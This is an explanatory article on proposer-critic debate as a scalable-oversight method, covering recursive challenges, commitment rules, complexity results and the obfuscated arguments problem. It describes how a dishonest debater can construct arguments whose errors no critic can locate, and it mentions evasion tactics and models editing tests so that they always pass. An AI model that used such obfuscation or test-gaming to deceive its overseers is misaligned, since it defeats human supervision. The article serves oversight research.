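# Asymmetric proposer-critic debate with recursive challenges to argument steps

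## What is a proposer-critic debate, and what is it for?

Proposer-critic debate is a way of supervising an AI system whose work is too long or too hard for a person to check. One AI model, the proposer, answers a question and supports the answer with a step-by-step argument. A second model, the critic, tries to refute it. The two narrow their dispute to one step, then to one part of that step, and so on, until a human judge with limited time and expertise can decide what remains. The judge's decision sets the reward both models receive in training, or determines whether people accept the answer.

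The method developed from a game that Irving, Christiano and Amodei described in *AI safety via debate* (2018), when all three worked at OpenAI. Theorists have revised the rules several times since, most recently in 2026.

### Work that nobody can grade

Developers improve a model partly by grading what it produces and training it to do more of what earns good grades and less of what earns bad ones. For some tasks a program can do the grading, for example by comparing a numerical answer with the right one or running tests on code. Many tasks have no such grader. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that carries out a whole research project in the quantitative social sciences. Such a project involves many small decisions with several defensible options, and some requirements that nobody thought to write down. For instance, the agent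 should not compute hundreds of statistics on different subgroups and then build the paper around the most surprising one, but a reader of the finished paper might never notice if it did.

Contracts raise a similar difficulty. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that a misplaced comma in a legal text has cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so a grade for a model-written contract should reflect every passage. But paying experts to read the entire contract for a single grade would be far too expensive.

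Careless grading also does harm, because a model learns whatever earns a good grade. Li and colleagues note that in coding environments with small configuration mistakes, models often find ways to cheat, such as editing the tests so that they always pass. Researchers call the general difficulty scalable oversight, which *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes as the problem of giving AI systems accurate feedback in training when human judges have limited skill and time.

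### From a large code change to a version number

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the remedy with a model learning to write large pull requests. A pull request is a set of code changes that a programmer submits for review before it enters a shared codebase.

Suppose the proposer writes a pull request and the critic, reviewing it, objects that one function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The proposer answers with a trace, a step-by-step record of what the function does with that input, which ends in the right value. The critic then contests only one step of the trace, a call to an outside library, saying the library does not behave as the proposer claims. The proposer cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the production environment runs a different version from the one documented. The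 judge can check that in a minute without having read the pull request.

By itself, a version number tells the judge very little about whether the pull request works. Whether the verdict is evidence about the rest of the code depends on how the dispute reached that question. If the critic chose the most promising line of attack and it failed, that is some evidence that the rest of the code is sound. But if the critic missed a bug somewhere else, the same verdict rewards faulty work. So a protocol (the rules of the debate and its scoring) needs some way to steer the dispute towards an error whenever there is one.

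Theorists picture the dispute as a tree. The claim at the top is that the pull request does its job. It splits into **subclaims**, such as the claim that a particular function is right, and each of those splits again. The claims at the bottom, called **leaves**, are small enough for the judge to check directly, like the one about the library version. The **width** *q* is the number of subclaims at each split, and the **depth** *d* is the number of splits before the judge decides. The depth in the story is three, because the dispute passes from the pull request to a function, then to a library call, then to a version number. If each split produced twenty subclaims, the tree would have 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 leaves, and the judge would check one. The proposer usually produces the tree as the debate goes along, so most of its branches never get written.

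The **aggregator** is the rule that combines the answers to the subclaims into an answer to the claim above them. For a pull request, the natural rule is "all must be true", since one broken function can break the whole change. Li and colleagues use a looser rule for their social-science agent. The agent claims that a certain modelling assumption is justified, and everyone agrees to accept this if a majority of the published papers in the area support it. Each subclaim is then that a particular paper is correct and supports the assumption.

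Their aggregator takes a claim *x*, its subclaims *y*₁ to *y*_q, and a proposed answer *z*ᵢ to each subclaim. It must return the correct answer to *x* whenever every *z*ᵢ is correct. The definition doesn't specify what happens when some of the answers are wrong, and the two rules differ greatly in that case. One false subclaim is enough to make an "all must be true" claim false, while a two-thirds majority of papers still holds after a few retractions. All parties agree on the aggregator before the debate starts, and people must be able to confirm that a given split into subclaims fits it. A debater who offers a split that the aggregator rejects loses immediately.

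The mathematics represents human judgement as a **human-judgement oracle**, which answers a yes-or-no question in a single step without showing how it reached the answer. In the 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a human rater answers when the judge questions the oracle. When a debater does so, the debater is predicting what a human would say, based on what it learned in pretraining or in earlier debates. Only the judge's questions take human time, so the theory counts them separately. The oracle can also stand for other outside evidence, such as a search result, a sensor reading or a look-up of the installed library version. The proofs take the oracle's answers as the standard of truth, so they offer no protection against mistakes that the human raters make consistently.

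A protocol should guarantee two things. **Completeness** means that an honest proposer with a correct pull request can win, whatever the critic does. **Soundness** means that a critic can beat a proposer whose pull request is faulty, whatever that proposer does. Either is trivial to get alone, since a judge could approve everything to achieve completeness or reject everything to achieve soundness. In the 2023 paper, the judge must say yes with probability at least *c* when the correct answer is yes, and at most *s* when it is no, where *c* is above one half and *s* is below it. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict widens the gap between these probabilities. Some later protocols state their guarantees in terms of expected reward, but completeness still depends on the proposer and soundness on the critic.

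Under both definitions, the honest side *can* win, but this is useful only if winning takes a feasible amount of computation, since a critic that needs centuries of computing to find the bug is no help.

### One answer under attack, or two answers in competition

Much of the experimental work on debate has instead used symmetric debate, in which the two models have the same job and differ only in who speaks first. In the 2018 proposal, two agents each answer a question, such as where to go on holiday, and a person decides who wins. One agent says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Later experiments often fix the answers in advance. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) defines debate as an exchange in which experts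 argue for fixed, opposing positions. A model may then have to defend an answer it does not believe. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) notes that this can happen even when the assigned answer is true.

In an asymmetric debate, the proposer chooses and defends the only answer under debate, and the critic doesn't need to offer an alternative. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend this form in their 2026 paper, partly because in open-ended tasks somebody has to produce a solution before anyone can argue about it. A symmetric debate about the pull request would need a second model to write a rival one. The judge would then learn at most which of the two was better, and one would win even if both were faulty.

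In this literature, "asymmetry" can also refer to a difference in capabilities rather than roles. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* uses "capability asymmetry" for the gap between a weak judge and the stronger experts it consults, which can exist whether or not the debaters share a role. The proposer and critic can be the same model in two roles. In the discussion beneath Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Irving says that the theory needs the two to be similar, because a much stronger proposer could make arguments that the critic cannot answer.

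The theory papers usually call the proposer Alice or the prover, and the critic Bob. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses the phrase "proposer-critic debate" for experiments on code and logic tasks. In the simplest procedure it arrives at, one model answers, another writes a critique, and the judge decides, without any tree. The protocols with mathematical guarantees for long arguments have to be more complex, and they handle the tree in different ways.

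### Who splits the claim, who picks the next step, and what the picker must know

In the code-review story, the proposer supplies the trace and so decides how the argument is divided into parts. Most recursive protocols give the proposer this power, which makes sense because the proposer built the thing in dispute, but a dishonest or careless proposer can misuse it. Brown-Cohen and Irving describe a pull request that puts all the logic for a task into one giant Python function. It is probably full of bugs, and its author probably could not say where they are. Barnes and Christiano named the general problem in *Debate update* (2020). An obfuscated argument contains an error that neither debater can feasibly locate. The parts can also be fixed in advance. In the simplest protocols of the 2023 paper, both models follow explicit instructions that they receive beforehand, so they can dispute only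 whether the proposer carried them out correctly.

After a claim is split into subclaims, one debater picks the subclaim on which the debate continues. The critic is a natural choice because it is looking for faults. Prover-estimator debate instead has the critic act as an estimator, assigning a probability to each subclaim before the proposer picks one. Although this lets the proposer choose which part of its own argument is examined, it works, to the extent that it does, because the proposer is rewarded for showing where the estimator's probabilities are wrong.

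The player who picks also needs knowledge, and what it must know can differ sharply even between protocols that give the pick to the same player. In the original recursive debate, the critic must know which subclaim is false. For the pull request, that means having found the bug, or at least the function that contains it. In prover-estimator debate, the proposer must know which probability is off and whether it is too high or too low. The protocol of Li and colleagues gives the pick back to the critic but lets it draw a subclaim at random, with odds computed from how much the conclusion depends on each one. This critic has to understand how the argument fits together but doesn't have to know whether any particular subclaim is true. Without that knowledge, it misses the error in many of its attempts.

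### A reward in training, or a check on one answer

A debate used to generate training rewards is a zero-sum game, so the critic loses whatever the proposer gains. Developers run debates on many questions and adjust both models to score better. They hope that once this process settles, the proposer will answer correctly. In the 2026 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues count a protocol as successful if the proposer answers almost all questions correctly at every equilibrium of the game, meaning every state in which neither model can do better by changing its strategy alone. Their theorem, however, uses a variant of equilibrium in which the proposer commits first and the critic responds.

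How to use the model after training is a separate decision. In the 2018 proposal, the trained model answers directly, with no need for a debate. In the 2023 paper, the debate continues without human raters, and users trust the proposer's output as long as the critic points out no flaw. Buhl and colleagues, who wrote their sketch at the UK AI Security Institute, would keep training the model during deployment to maintain its honesty. They also limit their argument to an AI research agent working inside an AI company, a setting that can tolerate some errors.

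A debate can also check a single answer from a model that never trained on debates. This use needs a stronger guarantee than training does. Training can work with a judge who is sometimes wrong, provided that correct answers earn more reward on average, and the 2026 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues proves a guarantee of this average kind. An average over many pull requests is less useful to someone deciding whether to merge a specific one. Li and colleagues prove their soundness guarantee for each individual claim, but a single debate may catch a false claim only with small probability, so the debate has to be repeated many times before the failure to find an error is strong evidence that the claim is true.

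## How can a judge settle a long argument by checking one step?

Suppose the pull request contains a function that adds up 1,024 payments one at a time. The proposer claims that the final balance is £61,440, and the critic disagrees. Repeating the sum would take the judge 1,024 additions, but with the halving procedure the judge only has to do one.

The proposer first states the balance after payment 512. This splits its claim into two smaller ones, that the first 512 payments take the balance from zero to that figure and that the other 512 take it from there to £61,440. If the final balance is wrong, at least one of these claims is false. The critic picks one it says is false, the proposer states the balance halfway through that stretch, and the critic chooses again. Each challenge halves the disputed stretch, so ten challenges reduce it from 1,024 payments to one. The judge then adds that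 payment to the balance the proposer gave before it and checks the result against the balance the proposer gave after it.

Suppose the proposer's only mistake was to add £90 for payment 700, which was really £40. A critic that has done the sum correctly sees that the balance after payment 512 is right, so it challenges the second half. The balance after payment 768 is £50 too high, so the error is in payments 513 to 768. The balance after payment 640 is right, so the error is in payments 641 to 768. Seven more challenges narrow this to payment 700.

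If the original claim is false, lying about the midpoints doesn't help the proposer. The disputed stretch starts from a right balance and ends at a wrong one. The critic can choose the second half if the midpoint is right and the first half if it is wrong. Either way, the chosen half also starts right and ends wrong, so the final addition starts from the right balance and arrives at the wrong one. If the original claim is true, the proposer can state the true balance every time, and any addition the critic's choices lead to is correct. The procedure is therefore sound and complete, as long as each side knows the true balances.

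Each extra challenge doubles the length of the argument the debate can cover. Twenty challenges are enough for about a million steps, and thirty for about a billion.

Irving and colleagues describe this procedure for simulating a process over an enormous number of steps, and a close variant for counting prime numbers. In the variant, the proposer states how many primes there are below some large number and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. The critic says which half has the wrong count, and they repeat this on the disputed half until the range contains a single number, which the judge tests for primality. The judge also has to confirm in each round that the counts for the two halves add up to the count for the whole. This means the judge makes more than one check, but the extra checks are far easier than counting the primes.

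Halving works only if each step has one right outcome. If the process involves chance, a dishonest proposer can pick a convenient outcome for every random event. If the proposer claims that 1,000 coin tosses all came up heads, a judge can't call any single toss wrong, even though the whole record is too unlikely to believe. Irving and colleagues note that one could fix the random numbers in advance as part of the question, but they doubt that real models could learn to play the resulting game, and they left the problem open.

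### More than two parts at a time

In the general form of the debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues call naive recursive debate, the proposer splits its claim into *q* subclaims instead of two halves and gives an answer to each. The critic picks one subclaim, and the proposer then defends its answer to it. The critic can also contest a "no" answer, such as the proposer's answer that a certain published paper does not support its conclusion. After *d* rounds, the judge checks one leaf.

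If the top answer is wrong, the critic can always challenge a wrong answer on the next level, because the aggregator would have given the right answer if every answer on that level were right. The same reasoning applies to the challenged subclaim, and so on down to a leaf.

Halving is the case with width *q* = 2, depth *d* = 10 and the aggregator "all must be true". A tree with 1,024 leaves could also have width 32 and depth 2. The critic would make two challenges instead of ten, but the proposer would write 32 subclaims each time, for a total of 64, compared with 20 for halving. In general, the proposer writes only *q* × *d* of the subclaims in a tree with *qᵈ* leaves. Wider splits need fewer rounds, but the judge has more subclaims to read when confirming that a split fits the aggregator.

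An argument that seems to have no branches, such as a long proof in which each lemma depends on the one before it, also fits this form. Irving and colleagues point out that the proposer can state what the first half of the proof establishes, and the critic can then choose which half to discuss.

### Holding the debaters to what they have said

Suppose the dispute over the payments has narrowed to payment 700, a £40 payment, and the proposer is about to lose. It can claim that the balance before the payment was £50 lower than the judge might think, and give a balance after it that follows correctly. Or it can keep the balance after the payment and raise the one before it by £50. Either change makes the addition work by moving the mistake to another payment, which the judge won't check.

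The proposer must therefore not be able to change an answer after giving it. The balances at both ends of the disputed stretch stay fixed, and the proposer may add only the middle one. The 2018 proposal by Irving and colleagues has a similar rule for ordinary conversation. In its debate about holidays, the agent that proposed Alaska loses if it switches to Hawaii after hearing the case for Bali.

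The critic must also be bound by its own claims. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in which the critic names a particular lemma as the *first* mistake and so accepts everything before it. When the proposer defends the lemma by citing earlier results, the critic can't reject those results one after another, so the dispute has to end at the inference from them to the lemma.

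A small experiment in the same paper measured the effect of this kind of commitment. Two programs saw an image of a handwritten digit, while the judge, an image classifier, saw only the pixels they revealed, one per turn. One program argued for the right digit and the other tried to make the judge choose a wrong one. With six random pixels, the judge identified 59.4% of the digits correctly. When the programs chose the six pixels, the honest program won 74.4% of debates if the liar could settle on any wrong digit as the game went on, and 88.9% if the liar had to name its digit at the start. With four pixels, this requirement raised the honest program's win rate from 59.7% to 85.2%. These debates had no tree of subclaims, and the liar committed only to an answer, not to the steps behind it, but they do show that a liar wins much more often when it can change its answer during the debate. Barnes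 and Christiano later used cross-examination against a related kind of evasion in trials with human debaters.

When the answers are short, the judge can enforce the rule by looking back at the transcript. But a real program's state, meaning everything in its memory at a given moment, can be far too large for that. Cryptographers had already solved this problem for a client with a weak computer who pays several servers to run the same program and doesn't trust any of them. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (2011) and later *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), both by Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, describe a method that always gives the client the right result if at least one server is honest.

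The method relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string. The function must be collision-resistant, meaning nobody can feasibly find two different files with the same string. A server can then commit to a huge memory state by sending only the state's hash. If the server later reveals the state, anyone can recompute the hash to check whether the server changed anything.

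If two servers report different results, the client acts as referee. Both servers started from the same state, so their runs must have diverged at some step. The referee asks each server for the hash of its state halfway through the run. If the hashes match, the runs diverged later; otherwise, they diverged earlier. The referee continues this binary search until it finds the first step where the servers started from the same state and reached different ones. It then runs that single step to see which server got it wrong. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the length of the run, as in the payments example. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum also built a prototype called Quin for ordinary Windows programs and tested it on commercial cloud servers.

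*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to neural network training. The system finds the training step at which two companies' records diverge, then the first operation within that step, such as a matrix multiplication, on which they disagree. The referee performs only that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

Between one search and the next, a dishonest company could commit to one result for the disputed training step and then present a list of operations that leads to a different result. Arun and colleagues prevent this in *Verde* with a Merkle tree, in which a computer hashes each item in a list, hashes those hashes together in groups, and continues until one string remains. That string commits the company to the whole list. In *Verde*, the string for a training step is the top of a tree built from all the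 operations in that step, so a list that doesn't reproduce the string immediately exposes the company.

Arun and colleagues also depart from the binary search. Hashing the state of a large model takes several seconds, so the companies in their protocol save perhaps twenty checkpoints during training and send the referee all the hashes together. After the referee finds the interval where the records first differ, the companies rerun only that interval, with finer checkpoints. With twenty checkpoints at each level, the reruns add up to less than 6% of the original training. In debate terms, they chose a large width and a small depth because a round uses more resources than a hash.

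In refereed delegation, unlike in debate, the referee finds the disagreement by comparing two records, so neither server has to point out an error. This requires two honest servers to produce identical records, which is difficult because different graphics chips add the same numbers in different orders and round the results differently. Arun and colleagues had to write a library of operations that fixes the order, which made training and running a small language model about 60% slower. Nothing would make two honest models write the same steps in a natural-language argument. The proposer-critic form avoids this problem by using a single argument, but the critic then has to locate the error itself.

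### Every problem in PSPACE

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory to show how much a debate could settle in principle. Complexity theory classifies yes-or-no problems by the resources a computer needs to solve them. P contains the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. **PSPACE** contains the problems it can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes. A machine with 100 bits of memory can pass through 2¹⁰⁰ states (about 10³⁰) before it has to repeat one, so even a small memory allows extremely long computations. Perfect play in Go is in PSPACE if the rules limit the number of moves to a polynomial in the size of the board.

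They proved that for every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge who reaches the right answer when the debaters play optimally, in a debate with a polynomial number of statements. Working alone, such a judge could solve only the problems in P.

The proof treats the judge as a procedure *H* that reads the question *Q* and the debaters' statements and returns yes or no. The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every".

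| Statements before the judge decides | When the answer is yes | Class |
|---|---|---|
| None | *H*(*Q*) | P |
| One, from the proposer | ∃*x* *H*(*Q*, *x*) | NP |
| Two, one from each side | ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*Q*, *x*, *y*) | Σ₂P |
| A polynomial number, in turn | ∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*Q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) | PSPACE |

With one statement, the proposer can show the judge a solution, so debates of this length can solve the problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. With two, the proposer wins if it can make a statement *x* that the judge accepts whatever reply *y* the critic gives. Each further turn adds another ∃ or ∀ to the formula. A standard theorem shows that every problem in PSPACE can be written in the form in the last row. Such a problem becomes a debate when the proposer takes the turns marked ∃, the critic takes those marked ∀, and the formula's *H*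 acts as the judge. The proposer can then win whatever the critic does if the right answer is yes, and the critic can win whatever the proposer does if it is no.

The halving procedure explains why such a short chain can describe such a long computation. A machine gets from state *a* to state *b* in 1,024 steps if *there is* a midpoint *m* such that, *for every* half of the journey (*a* to *m*, and *m* to *b*), it covers that half in 512 steps. The proposer's midpoint corresponds to ∃ and the critic's choice of half to ∀. Using this rule 100 times reduces a run of 2¹⁰⁰ steps to a single step. Conversely, a computer can find the winner of any polynomial-length debate by trying the lines of play one at a time and reusing the same memory, so these debates can't decide anything outside PSPACE.

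Li and colleagues trace the idea to a 1981 paper by Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer on alternating Turing machines, which are idealised computers that branch as they run. At some branching points the machine accepts if any branch accepts, and at others only if all of them do. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) turns the same alternation into a game on a logic circuit. One debater claims that the circuit outputs 0. At an AND gate, it must name an input to the gate that it says is 0. At an OR gate, its opponent must name an input that it says is 1. They work down the circuit until they reach one bit of the original data, which the judge reads. In 1997, Feige and Kilian had two competing provers address a judge directly, and found ways to settle PSPACE problems in fewer rounds than a single prover was known to need.

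Shamir proved in 1992 that a single prover can also convince a polynomial-time judge of the answer to any problem in PSPACE, so the size of the class is not in itself a reason to use two. A second prover helps when some steps depend on human judgement. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) note in *How to Avoid Debate* that the debate theorem still holds when the computation can consult an oracle, while Shamir's does not. With halving, someone only has to check the one step that remains, and a person can do that without being able to write the judgement as a formula, because the method never requires looking inside a step.

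Irving and colleagues call these results analogies and do not expect trainable models to solve every problem in PSPACE. They take the results as a sign that human feedback need not limit a model trained through debate.

### The cost of finding the faulty step

The theorem assumes optimal play. It guarantees that the critic has a winning reply but puts no limit on the computation needed to find it. In the payments example, the critic could pick which half to challenge because it had added up all the payments itself.

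For longer arguments this quickly becomes impossible. A debate over the number of primes below 2²⁰⁰ needs only 200 challenges and one primality test, which an ordinary computer can handle easily. But to answer the first midpoint, the critic has to know how many primes lie below 2¹⁹⁹. The best method that Irving and colleagues cite needs roughly 2¹⁰⁰ operations for numbers of this size, which would take about 40,000 years at a billion billion operations a second.

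A critic that doesn't know which half contains the wrong step can only guess. If one step in 1,024 is wrong and the critic picks a half at random each time, it makes all ten choices correctly in one of every 1,024 debates on average. The judge would do just as well by ignoring both debaters and checking a random step.

The 2018 theorem avoids the difficulty by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power, and *Debate is efficient with your time* does the same. Refereed delegation needs this assumption less, because the honest server only has to run the program the client paid it to run. An AI model's argument may contain steps the model reached by intuition, and there may be no program of manageable length for the critic to rerun.

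Chen and colleagues object that debate also assumes that the two models are equally able and that one of them is truthful, which may not hold in practice. Zero-sum scoring helps with the second assumption by giving the critic a reason to expose a false claim, but no scoring rule can give it the ability to do so. The proposal by Irving and colleagues depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, and they treat this as a claim to test in each setting. A theorem about debaters with unlimited computation can't settle whether it is true, because such debaters find both equally easy. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues made the question precise by limiting the honest debater's computation while leaving the dishonest debater's unlimited.

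## Why can a critic know that an argument is wrong and still lose?

In 2019 and 2020, researchers at OpenAI had people play the debaters to test the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the first half-year of trials, and Barnes and Christiano describe the later ones. The researchers changed the rules to address several weaknesses, but then found one that no rule change seemed to fix.

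The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought but little calculation. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the reader must say whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when the ice melts. It stays the same, because a floating object displaces its own weight in water. The debaters were researchers and paid contractors who understood the physics. One defended the right answer honestly, and the other defended a wrong answer by any means available. The judges knew little physics, and some were crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online.

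Both debaters had an answer to defend, so these were symmetric debates. But whenever they disputed one debater's argument, that debater was in the proposer's position and the opponent was in the critic's, so the trials are also relevant to asymmetric debate.

### How free-form debate broke down

At first the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters. The team planned to show the transcripts to many crowdworkers and compare their accuracy with that of people who had read no debate, or only a single explanation. They dropped this plan, partly because the crowdworkers rushed. Better judges could question the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate, but they still couldn't reliably find the right answer.

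The main problem was that dishonest debaters evaded questions. In one debate about ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied from place to place. The dishonest debater didn't want to answer, so he asked what "varying" meant and added a question of his own. After a few exchanges like this, the judge could no longer tell which objections still needed an answer. Dishonest debaters also did well when they got to choose the approach to the problem, because they could make a series of true statements that pointed to the wrong answer.

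Barnes and colleagues then aimed for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the transcript. Neither write-up gives the accuracy that judges reached, under the old rules or the new ones. The team chose to revise the rules quickly instead of collecting statistics, so the evidence consists of tactics they saw in transcripts and their impressions of which changes helped.

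### Listed claims and cross-examination

Under the new rules, each debater supported a position with two to four separate claims totaling no more than 250 characters. The opponent could object to any of them, and the debater then conceded or contested each objection. One contested objection became the whole subject of the next round, so a debater could no longer escape an awkward objection by changing the subject. The judge decided the last round, and its winner won the debate.

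This left open who should choose the objection. A liar who could choose could keep returning to the same harmless point. Barnes and Christiano deducted a small part of a debater's score for each choice. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is can choose several times, reach it, and win back more than the deductions. A liar attacking a correct argument keeps losing points because there is no mistake to find. The deductions therefore favour honesty only when the honest debater knows where the mistake is.

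Narrowing the dispute made it easier to use another trick, switching between two meanings of a phrase. In a debate about an iceberg with air inside, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice together with its air. The ice alone does displace more water after the air escapes, but the tub would overflow only if the ice and air together displaced more, and they don't. The dishonest debater used whichever meaning suited the claim under attack. The honest debater could see the switch but had trouble explaining it to a judge in 250 characters.

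The remedy was **cross-examination**. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater at that point, and the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy hasn't seen the later turns, so it can't tailor its answer to them. If it says "the iceberg" means the ice alone, the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to overflow. If it says the term includes the air, the honest debater attacks the claim that displacement increases. If it gives different answers when asked several times, the honest debater can quote the contradiction to the judge, who doesn't have to read the rest of the questioning.

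Because a person can't be copied as easily as an AI model, the trials with human debaters used substitutes for a saved copy. In one, whenever an answer surprised the questioner, the debaters went back to the original statement and replayed the debate from there. In another, a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that statement answered the question.

Barnes and colleagues write that cross-examination "seems to help in practice", which is an impression rather than a measured effect. They also show mathematically that if the debaters have unlimited computing power, cross-examination expands the class of problems that debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long. Like the earlier theorem, this result assumes that an honest debater can find any error.

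Many of the crowdworkers who judged the later trials seemed inattentive, so Barnes and Christiano screened them with five critical reasoning questions and a quiz of easy physics problems. They accepted people who answered every reasoning question correctly but missed at least one physics problem. Such judges could follow an argument but probably couldn't solve the puzzle without help.

### The mistake that nobody could find

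Barnes played both sides of a debate about whether water squirts equally far from two pipes. She was confident that it does if there is no friction, since otherwise one could build a perpetual-motion machine. But on the dishonest side, she could appeal to Bernoulli's principle, which says that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. The principle seemed to imply different pressures in the two pipes, and so jets of different lengths. She was fairly sure that something in this argument was wrong but couldn't say what. Cross-examination doesn't help here, because the copy of the debater doesn't know where the mistake is either.

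Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which steps are false. A few false steps are enough to produce the conclusion, and the argument has too many steps to check. The critic can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes, gives a cleaner example. No known method can find its factors in a feasible time, but a computer can quickly show that it is composite (not prime) with the Miller–Rabin test. The test builds on the fact that if *n* is an odd prime, dividing 2ⁿ⁻¹ by *n* leaves a remainder of 1. For *n* = 77 the remainder is 9, so 77 can't be prime, and the calculation shows this without finding the factors 7 and 11. The full test adds further checks because a few composite numbers also leave a remainder of 1.

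Suppose the proposer claims that RSA-2048 is prime. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' version, the proposer splits the range of possible factors into intervals and claims that none contains a factor. The critic picks an interval, the proposer splits that one too, and they continue until one number remains. The judge then divides RSA-2048 by this number to see whether it is a factor.

Both debaters can run the Miller–Rabin test, so both know that at least one interval must contain a factor. But the critic would have to factor RSA-2048 to choose the right interval every time, while the proposer can maintain the lie just by repeating "no factor here".

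A composite number always has a factor no larger than its square root, so the proposer needs to cover only about 2¹⁰²⁴ numbers. With four intervals at each split, the debate takes 512 rounds to reach one number. A critic that guesses in every round has about one chance in 2¹⁰²⁴, a 309-digit number, of finding the smaller factor.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular lie would succeed in practice. If the rules allowed the critic to bring its own evidence, it could present the test result and a proof that the test is reliable. The proposer might reply that the proof must contain a mistake it can't find, just as the critic says about the intervals. But a judge could see that checking a short proof is much easier than factoring a huge number, and so distrust a proposer that can't find the supposed mistake. The false arguments in the physics debates gave the judge no similar sign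 that they were wrong.

### How to spread the doubt evenly

Barnes and Christiano show how to build an obfuscated argument for any false claim *F*. The construction uses statements whose truth neither debater knows, and it doesn't require cryptography.

The proposer chooses a statement *A* that is as likely to be true as false. It supports the false claim *F* with two subclaims, "*A* is true" and "if *A* is true, then *F* is true". Together they imply *F*. In formal logic, an "if … then" claim is false only when the first part is true and the second is false. Since *F* is false, exactly one of the subclaims is false: the second if *A* is true, and the first if *A* is false. The critic knows this but has no better than an even chance of picking the false one.

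The proposer can defend each subclaim in the same way, using another uncertain statement. For example, it can support *A* with "if *B*, then *A*" and "if that conditional is true, then *A* is true". Now there are four subclaims. Again exactly one is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. After ten such splits there are 1,024 claims, each with a 1 in 1,024 chance of being false.

The method is looser in ordinary language. The liar looks for a subclaim that sounds like something an honest debater would say and that has about an even chance of being true if the main answer is wrong. He argues that the subclaim is true and supports his answer, then defends it in the same way. Each time, either he is defending something true or he gains another false assumption. After enough repetitions, he has many false assumptions he can use to defend the wrong answer.

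Barnes and Christiano thought they could construct such arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. They published argument trees for several puzzles, including the iceberg, and saw no way to find the flaws without examining every claim. But in a podcast interview with Filan (2021), Barnes said the team had not robustly shown by experiment that the strategy works. They had written some of these arguments, "eyeballed" them, and judged that a practised liar could produce more.

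Brown-Cohen and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the same trials, that obfuscation arose naturally there and that training would probably lead to it in some settings. The trials show that the difficulty can appear without anyone intending it, as in Barnes's debate about the pipes, but they don't show how often a trained liar would win against a trained critic. The primality example is better supported, because it needs only the widely held assumption that factoring is hard.

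### One debate in 1,024

A critic that guessed at all ten halvings of the 1,024 payments would find the one error in one debate out of 1,024 on average. The odds are the same if each claim splits into four subclaims over five levels, because this tree also has 4⁵ = 1,024 leaves. A critic that knows where the false leaf is can reach it in five choices, but one that picks uniformly at random has a one-in-four chance of choosing correctly at each level.

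If the debate is repeated with new random choices each time, the critic needs about 3,070 debates for a 95% chance of finding the error. The judge checks one leaf per debate, so this takes about three times as many checks as going through all 1,024 leaves, which would find the error for certain. With ten levels instead of five, there would be more than a million leaves.

The threat of being caught also adds little incentive to be honest. If the proposer scores 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, a proposer with one hidden error scores 0.998 on average, while a proposer with a correct argument scores 1. A heavier penalty for losing would widen the gap, but a judge who makes mistakes would impose it on honest proposers almost as often as on dishonest ones. For example, a judge who misjudges 1% of leaves would reject the correct argument in about 10 debates out of 1,000 and the false one in about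 11.

A critic that guesses has better odds when there are many errors. If 100 of the 1,024 leaves are false, it will reach a false one in about a tenth of debates. But a proposer may be able to keep the number of false leaves small. Barnes and colleagues imagine a dispute over how many numbers in a large range have a certain property, where the debaters can count exactly in short stretches but only estimate in longer ones. Suppose the proposer's total is too high by 16. It adds 8 to its estimate for each half of the range, then 4 to each quarter, and so on. A critic that can only estimate can't tell these excesses from ordinary errors of estimation. After four halvings, each stretch is too high by about one. Counts are whole numbers, so an error of one can't be split, and halving a wrong stretch now gives one right count and one wrong one. After ten halvings, only 16 of the 1,024 stretches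 have the wrong count, and a critic that guesses will reach one of them in one debate out of 64.

### Who has to prove what

When the critic says that an argument contains a mistake but can't say where, the judge needs some rule for deciding.

One possible rule is to accept the argument unless the critic shows a flaw. The proposer can then win almost every time with an obfuscated argument. In training, this rule rewards careless reasoning as well as deliberate deceit, provided the mistakes are hard to find. If the right answer takes more work than a plausible wrong one, training may push the model towards the wrong one.

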